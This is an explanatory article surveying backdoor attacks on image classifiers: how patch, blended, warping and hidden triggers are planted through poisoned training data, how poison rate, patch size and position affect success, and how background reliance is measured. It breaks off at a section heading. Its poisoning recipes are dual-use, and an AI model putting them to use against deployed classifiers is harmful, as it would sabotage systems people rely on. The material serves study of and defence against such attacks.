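# Backdoor triggers in image backgrounds and classifiers' reliance on what is not the object

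## Image classifiers, poisoned training data and backdoor triggers

A backdoor attack tampers with an image classifier's training so that the classifier works normally on ordinary photographs but gives an answer of the attacker's choice whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears. The simplest trigger is a small patch, such as a coloured square. The attacker adds the patch to some of the training images and labels those images with the class they want the classifier to give later, called the target label. Training on this data produces a backdoored model.

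The patch does not have to overlap the object. If it covers only grass in the corner of a photograph of a horse, the backdoored model will still output "dog". Why a few background pixels can outweigh the whole horse needs explaining. This effect has also encouraged the common claim that classifiers which already rely on backgrounds are more vulnerable to such attacks.

### From pixels to a label

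A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 3,072 of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In a neural network the function is a chain of layers, as described in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced the backdoor attack. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds constants, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. The last step, the softmax, turns the outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, so that they can be treated as probabilities.

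The image classifiers in this literature are mostly convolutional networks. Their layers apply small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in the image, so a filter that responds to a shape in the middle of the picture also responds to it in the corner. Nothing in this design separates the object (the pixels of the thing the label names) from the background (all other pixels). The input for a 32×32 colour image is 3,072 pixel values, with no outline marking the object.

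Training adjusts the model's weights on a collection of labelled images to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The usual loss for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. If the label is "horse", the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives horse a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. The training algorithm adds up the losses over the images and changes the weights slightly to reduce the total, repeating this many thousands of times. It finds good weights but not the best possible ones, because finding those is too hard in general.

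The training loss uses only images and labels. It has no term for whether a prediction relies on the horse or on the fence behind it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the resulting problems, uses the example of a model that sorts landbirds from waterbirds. The model has no definition of a waterbird, but water behind the bird predicts the label quite well, so weights that respond to water lower the loss. A photographer's signature would have the same effect if it appeared only on the waterbird pictures. The survey treats data poisoning as another case of this problem, in which somebody deliberately adds a misleading correlation to the data.

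A network does not necessarily learn every pattern that would help it. According to the survey, training tends to favour a misleading pattern over the intended features when the pattern is easier to learn or predicts the label with less noise. A fixed patch that always comes with the same label is easy to learn and predicts the label with little noise.

### Planting the patch

Let x be the original image and d an array of the same size that holds the patch. Let m be a mask, again of the same size, with a 1 wherever the patch goes and a 0 everywhere else. The patched image is then

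x' = (1 - m) * x + m * d

where * multiplies the arrays entry by entry. Where the mask is 0 the pixel keeps its old value, and where it is 1 the patch replaces the pixel completely. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) gives the operation in this form. The area involved can be tiny: a patch of three pixels by three covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, less than 1%.

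A trigger is on-object if the ones in the mask cover any part of the object the label names, and off-object if they all lie in the background. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a theoretical paper, requires that a trigger leave the image's true label unchanged, though a person may notice the trigger. An off-object patch easily meets this condition because it covers none of the object.

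The attacker also chooses whether to change the labels. In dirty-label poisoning, they change the labels of the altered images to the target label. In clean-label poisoning, every label stays correct, so in practice the attacker alters images that already belong to the target class. A person checking these labels against the pictures would find nothing wrong. However, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, that clean-label attacks usually need more altered images.

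Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten equal classes, one of which is dogs. An attacker picks 500 images that do not show dogs, puts the same small patch in the corner of each, well away from the object, and changes each label to "dog". The set now has 5,500 images labeled "dog" instead of 5,000. If the attacker drew evenly from the other nine classes, each has lost about 56 images, or roughly one in ninety. Someone looking through the data could easily miss the change.

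The change is large for training, however, because all 500 patched images are labeled "dog", compared with 5,000 (10.1%) of the 49,500 images without the patch. The patch therefore predicts the label perfectly in this training set, which makes it more reliable than a good clue such as a floppy ear.

The example is close to what researchers do. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues put a small red square on a random 1% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and gave all the altered images the same label.

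### Three numbers

The poison rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered or relabelled, here 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. Some papers on clean-label attacks instead count the share of one class. By that measure, 500 altered dog images would give a rate of 10%, because this training set has 5,000 dog images.

Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target label.

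Not every definition includes the words "not of the target class". The formula in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues' survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) averages over all test images. With ten equal classes, an accurate model without a backdoor would score about 10% on that formula just by recognising dogs with a patch in the corner. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) leaves the target class out.

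Even the stricter version has a baseline above zero, because models without a backdoor also misclassify images. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured how often a model trained on clean labels classified triggered images of one class as another. The rate was 0.1% for trucks and deer and 6.1% for dogs and cats. A reported success rate of 6% would therefore be evidence of a backdoor for trucks and deer, but not for dogs and cats.

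### Why a clean test misses it

Clean accuracy depends only on how a model classifies images without the patch. Two models can classify all of these images identically but differ on every patched image, so no clean test set can distinguish them. Adding more clean images only makes the estimate of clean accuracy more precise.

The user whom Gu and colleagues describe is in this situation. The user holds back some labelled images, measures the finished model's accuracy on them, and accepts the model if it is accurate enough. An attacker who wants the model accepted will make sure it passes this test. The trigger also has to be rare in normal use, or the odd predictions would soon attract attention. If the trigger is rare enough, backdoors "can stay hidden indefinitely until activated by an input", as Wang, Yao and colleagues write in *Neural Cleanse*, a paper on detecting them.

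In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) stamped a white three-by-three-pixel square into the bottom right corner of small grey images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They relabelled the stamped images as a single class and trained three simple classifiers, none of them a neural network, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data poisoned. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% in every case. Accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 1.15 percentage points for the digits. The largest drop overall was 3.3 points, for a linear classifier on the clothing images with 20% of the data poisoned.

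So a backdoor is not always fully hidden. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect might notice a 3.3-point drop, but could not tell from the drop alone that a backdoor had caused it. These poison rates are also five to twenty times the rate in the dog example, where far more of the training labels are left intact.

### Three ways in

How an attacker gets a backdoor into a model determines how much else they can change. Gu and colleagues begin with outsourced training. Large networks are expensive to train, so a user may send the network's design and the training data to an outside company, which returns the trained weights. A dishonest trainer can do anything that yields weights of the right shape and acceptable accuracy, including adding poisoned images, changing the training algorithm's settings, or even writing the weights by hand.

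A user can also download a pretrained model and adapt it to a new task, which takes a fraction of the time needed to train one from scratch. In this case the attacker plants the backdoor before the user downloads the model, so the backdoor has to survive the adaptation. Gu and colleagues found that this is possible. After a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs was retrained on Swedish ones, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average.

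The weakest attacker can only alter data. Developers often gather training images from public sources, and anyone who controls some of those sources can slip in altered pictures without access to the training process. An attacker may not need many, since Khaddaj and colleagues cite work in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough for a dataset collected from the web. The attack on the dog classifier requires only this ability to alter data and the ability to set the labels.

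Most of the evidence for all three routes comes from laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues point out that poisoning is hard in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases they list involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware detection service, but no image classifiers.

### Neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks also make classifiers give wrong answers, and newspaper accounts tend to run them together.

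Ordinary data poisoning aims to make the model worse in general. The crudest method is to give training images random wrong labels. When Khan and Abusaqer did this to 20% of the digits, one of their linear classifiers lost 7 percentage points of clean accuracy, which any routine test would detect. But a drop in accuracy doesn't reliably distinguish this attack from a backdoor. Their random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points to wrong labels, about as little as it lost to the backdoor. The main difference is that a backdoor gives the attacker a pattern they can use on any image, while random wrong labels only make the model somewhat worse.

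An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, without any tampering with the network's training. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They chose an image and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. They found one for every image they tried, on every network in the study. The altered images looked the same as the originals, but a well-known network of the time classified a whole series of them as ostriches. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in models that nobody has sabotaged.

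An adversarial example normally fits one image, but an adversarial patch works on many. Such a patch is easy to mistake for a backdoor trigger because both are small, visible and reusable. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) placed a patch on random photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its pixels until networks trained on unpoisoned data tended to output "toaster". They then printed the patch as a sticker. One network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was placed on the table, the network output "toaster" with 99% confidence.

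The order of events is different, though. Whoever makes an adversarial patch has to take the model as it is and search for a pattern to which its weights already respond, and the result is a garish swirl. A backdoor attacker picks the pattern first, which can be a plain red square, and lets training fit the weights to it. In principle, one can tell the two apart by testing the pattern on an honestly trained model of the same kind. An adversarial patch may well still work, whereas the red square should cause few mistakes beyond the usual rate. But choosing the pattern freely requires more access. In the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both the training data and the images presented later.

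The banana example also shows that pixels outside the object can determine the prediction of a network trained on unpoisoned data, since the sticker was on the table and covered no part of the fruit. Brown and colleagues suspected that this happens because a photograph may contain several things but has only one label, so the network has to learn which item stands out most, and their patch stands out more than any real object. They did not test this directly, but it fits one of their comparisons, in which a picture of a real toaster, pasted into the scene at the same sizes, fooled the networks far less often than the patch did.

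## The BadNets attack and the patch triggers that followed

Gu and colleagues explained why a backdoor might be possible by imagining an attacker who could redesign the victim's network. This attacker could easily build a backdoor with one network to classify the image as usual, a second to detect the trigger, and a small extra layer to output the attacker's label whenever the trigger was present. But the user normally fixes the network's design, so the attacker can change only the weights. In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested whether an ordinary network could do both tasks, first with handwritten digits and then with traffic signs.

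### One bright pixel

The digit images, from MNIST, are 28 by 28 pixels. The network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, and it classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was dark in all the unaltered images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident. This also means that both triggers lie outside the digit itself.

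To poison the data, they copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed their labels and put them in with the originals. In the simplest version, triggered images of one digit received the label of one other digit. They tried all 90 such pairs with the single-pixel trigger, which changes one of an image's 784 pixels. They counted errors against the attacker's labels, so a low error means that the attack worked. The highest error on triggered images was 0.09%, for 1s that the attacker wanted classified as 5s. The error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained network, and for some pairs it was slightly below.

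In the "all-to-all" version, the attacker wants the network to label a triggered 3 as a 4, a triggered 4 as a 5, and so on. The network must still recognise the digit, because the trigger pixel alone doesn't determine the label. The average error against the attacker's labels was 0.56%. The error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network trained without the backdoor. A background trigger can therefore change the label a network gives to an object that the network can still tell apart from others.

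Gu and colleagues then plotted the first-layer filters of the all-to-all networks and found a few that seemed to respond only to the trigger. These filters are fairly close to the imagined second network, except that they share layers with the first.

The conditions favored the attacker. In some runs, training did not converge until the researchers changed its settings, which an attacker who only supplies data could not do. They report success with triggered images making up 10% of the training set, ten times the rate Khaddaj and colleagues later used with their red square. A corner that is always dark is also an ideal place for a trigger, because nothing else there helps predict the label.

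### Stickers on stop signs

The second network was a detector that finds signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Gu and colleagues used three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each sign in the dataset of 8,612 images has a box marked around it, so they could paste the trigger near the bottom of the sign and scale it to the sign's size. They relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

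The backdoored detectors classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs, 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, against 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy fell more sharply in the target class, from 88.3% to 76.3% on clean speed-limit signs. A user who checked each class separately might well have noticed this drop.

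BadNets also tested the backdoor on a photograph of a real stop sign near the authors' office, with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it. The detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photograph cannot give a success rate, but it shows that a backdoor trained on digitally pasted squares can respond to a paper one.

Any trigger placed on an object can lower a model's accuracy, even if the model has no backdoor. In another experiment, BadNets gave the stickered signs random wrong labels so that the trigger would simply cause errors. The backdoored detector's accuracy on signs with the yellow square was 1.3%. But the accuracy of a detector without a backdoor also fell, from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on signs with the square, presumably because the square hid part of the sign.

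Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the sign detectors' last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. They found no first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger. They suggest that the network builds up its trigger detector over several layers because signs, and therefore the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles.

The backdoor survived retraining on Swedish signs because of these neurons. A user who adapts a network in this way often keeps the convolutional layers and retrains only the fully connected ones, so the trigger neurons stay in place. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly and 61.6% of those with the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points. A network adapted from the honestly trained American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%, a drop of 2.5 points. The 25-point fall in the paper's abstract matches a stronger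 variant, in which the researchers multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20. Accuracy with the trigger then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below that of the honestly trained network, and accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%.

The bright pixel is in the background, while the sticker is on the object. The sticker does not change what the sign means, since a stop sign with a note stuck to it is still a stop sign. Both triggers involve object-irrelevant reliance, meaning that the prediction depends on something that is not a property of the labelled object. Only the pixel also involves background reliance, in which the evidence lies in background pixels. Blacking out everything except the object would remove the pixel but not the sticker.

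### Later triggers

Researchers soon looked for triggers that are harder to see or that need no false labels. Some of these are still small patches that could lie in the background. Others change the whole image, so they can't be classed as on or off the object.

The label-consistent attack is a clean-label attack: it keeps the patch but leaves the poisoned images correctly labeled. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* tested a version whose trigger consists of small patterns in all four corners. This trigger is still local, and the corners of a photograph are usually background. The attacker also perturbs the picture slightly and adversarially to make the object a less useful clue. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack success rate was 88.6%, compared with 100% for an ordinary patch with changed labels.

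In a hidden-trigger attack, the labels are correct and the patch never appears in the training data. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who wants a network to classify mountain bikes as iPods. The attacker slightly alters photographs of iPods until the network's internal features for them are close to its features for a mountain bike with the patch. Training on these photographs teaches the network to associate these features with the label "iPod". When someone later pastes the patch on a picture of a mountain bike, the network produces similar features and may output "iPod". The patch is 30 by 30 pixels and could lie off the object.

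Subramanya and colleagues poisoned 600 images for each pair of classes, about 0.05% of ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They retrained only the last layer of each network. On a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares and processes them as a sequence, the hidden trigger succeeded 61.4% of the time and an ordinary visible patch 69.6%. The hidden trigger succeeded 34.8% of the time on a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and 83.9% on another transformer.

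The blended trigger gives up the patch. The attacker picks a second picture t, often a cartoon of Hello Kitty, and mixes it faintly into the whole of the original image x:

x' = (1 - a) * x + a * t

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how visible the second picture is. The formula resembles the one for a patch, but it uses the same fraction, a, for every pixel instead of a mask of ones and zeros. A blended trigger therefore covers both the object and the background.

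Sample-specific triggers differ from image to image. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) introduced one such method on the grounds that all earlier attacks had used the same triggers for every image. The marks can fall on the object in one image and beside it in the next. Another method, SSBA, uses a neural network to hide a short string in each image as faint changes spread over all of it.

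*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image instead of adding anything to it. It shifts the existing pixels by small amounts along a smooth, fixed pattern, so the whole image bends slightly and the trigger cannot be confined to the background. In the paper's inspection test, people mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% of the images with a patch.

Abbasi and colleagues also list semantic triggers, which are ordinary features such as the colour of someone's clothes or an object in the background. These can lie outside the labelled object, but they are part of the scene rather than an added patch.

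Whole-image triggers are harder to see than patches but can also be harder to plant. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of trigger while adapting pretrained networks, with at most 2% of the data poisoned. The best success rate was 99% for a patch, 90% for SSBA and 59% for warping. With 0.5% poisoned, SSBA reached at most 50% and warping at most 12%. Nguyen and Tran had achieved 99.55% with warping on CIFAR-10, but they controlled the training. They applied the trigger to 10% of the images and warped another 20% at random without changing their labels.

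### Size, position and colour

The same study by Abad and colleagues measures most systematically what makes a patch work. They trained more than 11,000 backdoored models, using four network designs and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. The patch was a square whose sides were 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's, so the largest covered 0.64% of the image. They placed it in one of the four corners or in the middle, made it black, white or green, and poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images.

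Patch size mattered more than the poison rate. With a black patch in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images and 1% of the training images poisoned, enlarging the patch's sides from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the success rate on ResNet-152 from 40% to more than 90%. In some settings, smaller patches had a success rate of only about 10%, which is close to no effect because the rate includes images that already belong to the target class. Once the patch was large, the poison rate made little difference.

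The effect of position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, patches smaller than 8% worked about equally well in any corner and worse in the middle, while position hardly mattered for the largest patches. On TinyImageNet, patches in the middle worked, but those in the corners mostly had success rates around 0%, rising to at most 40% for a large green patch.

Abad and colleagues attribute the difference to framing. MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures have the object in the centre, so a patch in the middle covers part of what the network needs, whereas objects in TinyImageNet are often off-centre. This makes sense for MNIST, where only a patch in the middle covers the digit. It is less convincing for TinyImageNet, since off-centre objects do not explain why corner patches would fail almost completely. The study also did not sort images by whether the patch touched the object, so its comparison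 of corners with centres is only a rough substitute for comparing off-object with on-object triggers.

No colour or position was best in every case, and colour mattered mainly through its contrast with the image. A black patch in the corner of an MNIST image did poorly because the corner was already black, while a white one worked. On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the training images poisoned, the attack's success rate against one network was about 10% with the smallest black patch and almost 90% with a white patch of the same size. The two patches were in different corners, but the choice of corner made no noticeable difference on this dataset.

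### How much poison, and which models

Success rates rise with the poison rate, but there is no single threshold in the literature. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, list the lowest rate at which each of ten attacks exceeded 90% success. Their figures are 7% for the original patch attack, 7% for blending, 10% for warping, 0.4% for the label-consistent attack and at most 0.01% for their own method. Their method poisons images near the boundary between two classes, where a few examples can move the boundary a long way. Its trigger is a faint pattern rather than a visible patch.

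The 7% threshold for an ordinary patch seems inconsistent with other results. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* reports 100% attack success on CIFAR-10 for a three-by-three-pixel patch with only 1% of the images poisoned, and Abad and colleagues exceeded 90% at the same poisoning rate. The threshold evidently depends on the patch, the network and the training procedure, so the list does not establish a general ranking.

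The success of a backdoor also depends on the model. In the experiments of Abad and colleagues, a large network of the VGG family was usually the easiest to backdoor and the older AlexNet the hardest. They suggest that models with more capacity can store more patterns from a small part of the data. But the amount of the network they retrained also had a large effect. When they retrained only AlexNet's last layer, the attack's success rate was close to zero, and it rose when they retrained all of the fully connected layers. They conclude that a backdoor is easier to plant when training starts from scratch, but they do not know the main reason for AlexNet's resistance.

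A few background pixels can decide a classifier's prediction even when the classifier has little capacity and is not a neural network. In the 2026 evaluation by Khan and Abusaqer, which used no neural networks, the lowest attack success rate was 96.7%, for logistic regression, a linear classifier, on clothing images with 5% poisoned. The random forest reached 100% on the digits at every poison rate and at least 99.2% on the clothing. The classifiers received each image as a list of 784 numbers, so they had no filters and no information about which pixels are neighbours. Because the trigger always occupied the same nine pixels, it gave them nine useful entries in the list.

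### Moving the patch

A patch trigger may fail if it is moved slightly. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a three-by-three square at the bottom right as the trigger, then moved the square in the test images. A shift of two or three pixels cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Flipping the image from left to right, which puts the square at the bottom left, cut it to about 1%.

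A convolutional filter responds to a shape wherever it occurs, but the later layers can still use the shape's location. In the digit network of Gu and colleagues, for example, the last convolutional stage produces 32 four-by-four grids, and the next layer has a separate weight for every cell, so the network can treat a bright spot at the bottom right differently from the same spot at the top left. If the trigger is always in one place during training, the network is never trained to respond to it elsewhere.

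The restriction largely disappears when the trigger's position varies during training. *Explainability Matters* (2021) describes a backdoor in a chest X-ray classifier that is triggered by a small block of black pixels. The success rate was still at least 96.3% when the block was at a random location in each image. A single black pixel could work, although larger blocks did better. A random location is sometimes on the lungs and sometimes off them, so this kind of backdoor can work with triggers on or off the object.

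The network's design also affects where the trigger works, at least in object detectors. *DETOUR* (2026) reports that alternating the patch between two positions during training made the trigger work over a wider area, but only near those positions. But for DETR, a transformer-based detector, the score for responding to shifted patches stayed at about 83 whether the patch moved in steps of two, three or four, so the trigger did not have to line up with the training positions.

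### On the object or off it

Few studies put the same trigger on and off the object and measure the difference. The clearest comparison is in face recognition. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers with and without seven everyday items, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and clip-on earrings. They used these photographs to adapt pretrained face-recognition networks, poisoning 25% of the training images. On one network, six items had attack success rates of at least 98%, but the earrings reached only 69%.

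The researchers used digital editing to move the items, then trained new models for the new positions to test whether the earrings themselves or their position caused the problem.

| Trigger | Success rate on the face | Success rate off the face | Clean accuracy, trigger on the face | Clean accuracy, trigger off the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99% | 69% | 100% | 91% |
| Bandana | 98% | 72% | 100% | 93% |
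| Sunglasses | 99% | 81% | 100% | 90% |

Position was clearly the problem, since earrings worked as well as sunglasses when placed in the middle of the face. Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers fail when they are not on the face, but "fail" is too strong a word for success rates of 69% to 81%, since a model without a backdoor assigned only about 10% of the images to the target person. The drop in clean accuracy may be a bigger problem for an attacker, because a user could notice a loss of seven to ten points.

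The paper's explanation is that these networks depend mainly on facial features, and its heatmaps support this. The networks had learned this dependence from a large collection of faces before the attack, which retrained only the last two layers, so the earlier layers could not become more sensitive to the area around the face. In the digit experiment, by contrast, Gu and colleagues retrained the whole network, and a single background pixel was enough. The face results are what one would expect if a network's existing reliance on certain features affects where a trigger can go. But the experiment varied the trigger's position, not the network's reliance on backgrounds. Also, a trigger that is off the face is not quite off the object, because the label names a person and earrings hang from that person's ears.

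A background trigger might also be at a disadvantage in mixture-of-experts models, a recent type of vision model. These models divide the image into small patches and send them to specialised sub-networks, called experts. To save computation, each patch goes to only some of the experts, and some models discard low-scoring patches altogether. The discarded patches tend to be background, so a trigger in the corner might never reach an expert.

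te Lintelo, Chan and Picek (2025), in *BadPatches*, tested this on four such models. One trigger was a black square of 12 by 12 pixels in the top left corner. The other consisted of 16 tiny squares in the most prominent parts of the foreground, and altered the same total of 144 pixels. The table gives the success rates when 0.05% of the training images were poisoned.

| Model | Share of patches the model keeps | Square in the corner | Small squares in the foreground |
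|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE | 50% | 1.6% | 84.5% |
| E³ | 30% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| ViMoE | 100% | 15.6% | 87.1% |
| pMoE | 25% | 58.5% | 96.6% |

The foreground trigger worked better on every model, and on V-MoE the gap was very large. Discarded patches can't fully explain this, because ViMoE keeps every patch and still had a gap of more than 70 points, while E³ discards 70% of them and had a gap of less than 10. The comparison also changes both the trigger's location and the number of copies, since the foreground trigger appears 16 times. The models also used different datasets, so the same poison rate means roughly 640 images for V-MoE and 25 for ViMoE.

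Another experiment does favour the discarding explanation for V-MoE. With 0.1% of the images poisoned, te Lintelo and colleagues divided each image into fewer, larger patches, while the model still kept half of them. The corner square's success rate rose from 63.6% with 576 patches to 81.5% with 16. When patches are larger, the one containing the square is more likely to include part of the object too, which makes the model more likely to keep that patch.

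Poisoning more of the images also made up for the poor position. With 5% of them poisoned, the corner square succeeded at least 97.5% of the time on all four models.

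## What it means for a classifier to rely on the background

The face-recognition results of Wenger and colleagues raise the possibility that a classifier responds more readily to a trigger in the background if it relies more on backgrounds in general. Testing this requires a measure of background reliance, but researchers use that term for at least four different claims.

Suppose a classifier outputs "bird" for a photograph of a gull over the sea. Someone who says that it relies on the sea could mean any of these:

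1. The sea appears behind birds more often than behind other things, so it is a clue to the label.
2. Replacing the sea with another background would change the classifier's output.
3. The classifier would get this photograph wrong without the sea.
4. A heatmap of the prediction lights up over the sea.

In photographs, the sea is a clue that a bird is a gull, whether or not anyone trains a classifier to use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes a similar distinction, using "spurious correlation" for the pattern in the data and "shortcut" for a model's use of it. A heatmap is computed from the network to mark the regions behind a prediction, but it can mark the wrong ones. Only the claims that changing the sea would change the output and that the classifier needs the sea are causal. An experimenter can check them by changing the sea, leaving the gull alone,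 and running the same classifier again.

A classifier's prediction can depend on the background even if the classifier doesn't need the object's usual background to recognise it. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) cut aeroplanes and other objects out of photographs and pasted them onto plain grey and onto eight kinds of background. Averaged over 20 ImageNet classifiers, accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 percentage points lower on buildings than on grey, so the background mattered a great deal. But accuracy was also 4 to 6 points lower on clouds and sky than on grey, so the classifiers did not need a sky to recognise an aeroplane.

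### Irrelevant to the object, but not in the background

All four claims concern background pixels, so testing them can miss that a classifier depends on something irrelevant on the object, such as the sticker on the stop sign. If an experimenter cut out the sign with its sticker and pasted it into images of a dozen other streets, a backdoored detector would probably output "speed limit" for every one. The experimenter would find that the detector doesn't rely on the background, even though its prediction depends on the sticker.

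The experimenter would have to remove the sticker without changing the sign or the street to find this dependence. A good score on a background test therefore does not show that a classifier uses only properties of the object.

### Building ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues introduced ImageNet-9, the best-known background test, in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They grouped several hundred ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They kept only photographs with exactly one marked box around an object, then used the GrabCut algorithm to trace the object's outline inside the box. For the test set, they also removed bad cut-outs by hand, such as those that missed the object or kept much of its surroundings.

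They could then recombine objects and backgrounds. One version of the test set puts each object on a background from another photograph of the same class, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. A second version uses a background from a random class. A third always uses the next class in the list, so objects of a given class always appear on backgrounds from the same wrong class. Other versions show the object on black, or remove the object and fill the hole with copies of a strip of the background.

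### The background gap

The background gap is the accuracy with same-class backgrounds minus the accuracy with random-class backgrounds. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues measured 82.3% and 76.3%, a gap of 6.0 points.

Comparing random backgrounds directly with the original photographs would overstate the network's reliance on the background. The same network classified 96.2% of the originals correctly, and its accuracy fell by 19.9 points when the objects were moved to random backgrounds. But it fell by 13.9 points even with same-class backgrounds. Cutting out an object leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background, and the new scene never quite fits the object. These problems affect both sets of composites, so subtracting the random-background accuracy from the same-class accuracy largely removes their effect.

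The comparison is causal because the object stays the same. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which uses the benchmark, pairs two composites only if they show the same cut-out object in the same place and at the same size.

The gap was between 6 and 14 points for the five ImageNet-pretrained networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, and between 13 and 22 points for five networks trained directly on the nine classes, using a set with about four times as many images. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a gap of 14.3 points, more than twice that of the pretrained ResNet-50.

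Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's larger number of classes explains the difference, since distinguishing 116 breeds of dog might force a network to use the dog rather than the background. They trained networks on the same images with finer and finer labels, but going from nine classes to 144 reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Training on more images of the same classes had no noticeable effect. Xiao and colleagues left the question open. The gap evidently depends on how a network is trained as well as on its design, so a figure from one training setup should not be used for another.

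### Backgrounds on their own

Xiao and colleagues measured how much information backgrounds carry by training networks on pictures with the objects removed. These networks classified roughly 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

Some of this information comes from the hole left by removing the object, because the size of the hole hints at what the object was. A network trained only on objects against black had no backgrounds to learn from, yet it scored about 23% on the background-only pictures. The hint is much stronger if the hole keeps the object's outline. Networks trained and tested on black silhouettes in their original surroundings reached 71%.

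Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only that backgrounds are informative, not that a network trained on whole photographs uses them. But the ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes scored 43.6% on background-only pictures, despite never having trained on any. The ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 scored only 17.8%.

### Photographs that need their background

Xiao and colleagues counted a test photograph as needing its background if the network classified it correctly but misclassified the same object on a random background. For a network trained on the ordinary nine-class images, this was true of about 35% of the photographs.

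The 35% figure is probably too high. The network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the originals to 73.8% on composites with same-class backgrounds, so some of the 35% must be photographs that the network got wrong because of the cutting and pasting. The original background caused a mistake in about 3% of cases, meaning that the network classified the object correctly once it was on a different background. The background therefore helps much more often than it hurts in ordinary photographs.

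### The worst background for each object

A random background is a mild test because most backgrounds do not strongly suggest any class. Xiao and colleagues therefore searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one that made the classifier output the background's class instead of the object's.

This figure shows that a bad background exists but doesn't measure how likely a photographer is to come across it. More strikingly, some backgrounds worked on many objects. One background from an insect photograph made a ResNet-50 output "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects. When the researchers could choose any of the insect backgrounds for each object, they could get this result for 66.6% of them. Most insect backgrounds worked on far fewer objects than the best one.

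A single background that fools the classifier on 52% of objects is a natural trigger, a feature of unaltered data that changes predictions as a planted trigger would. But the background replaces everything around the object, while planted patches covering less than 1% of the image often succeed more than 90% of the time.

### Training on random backgrounds

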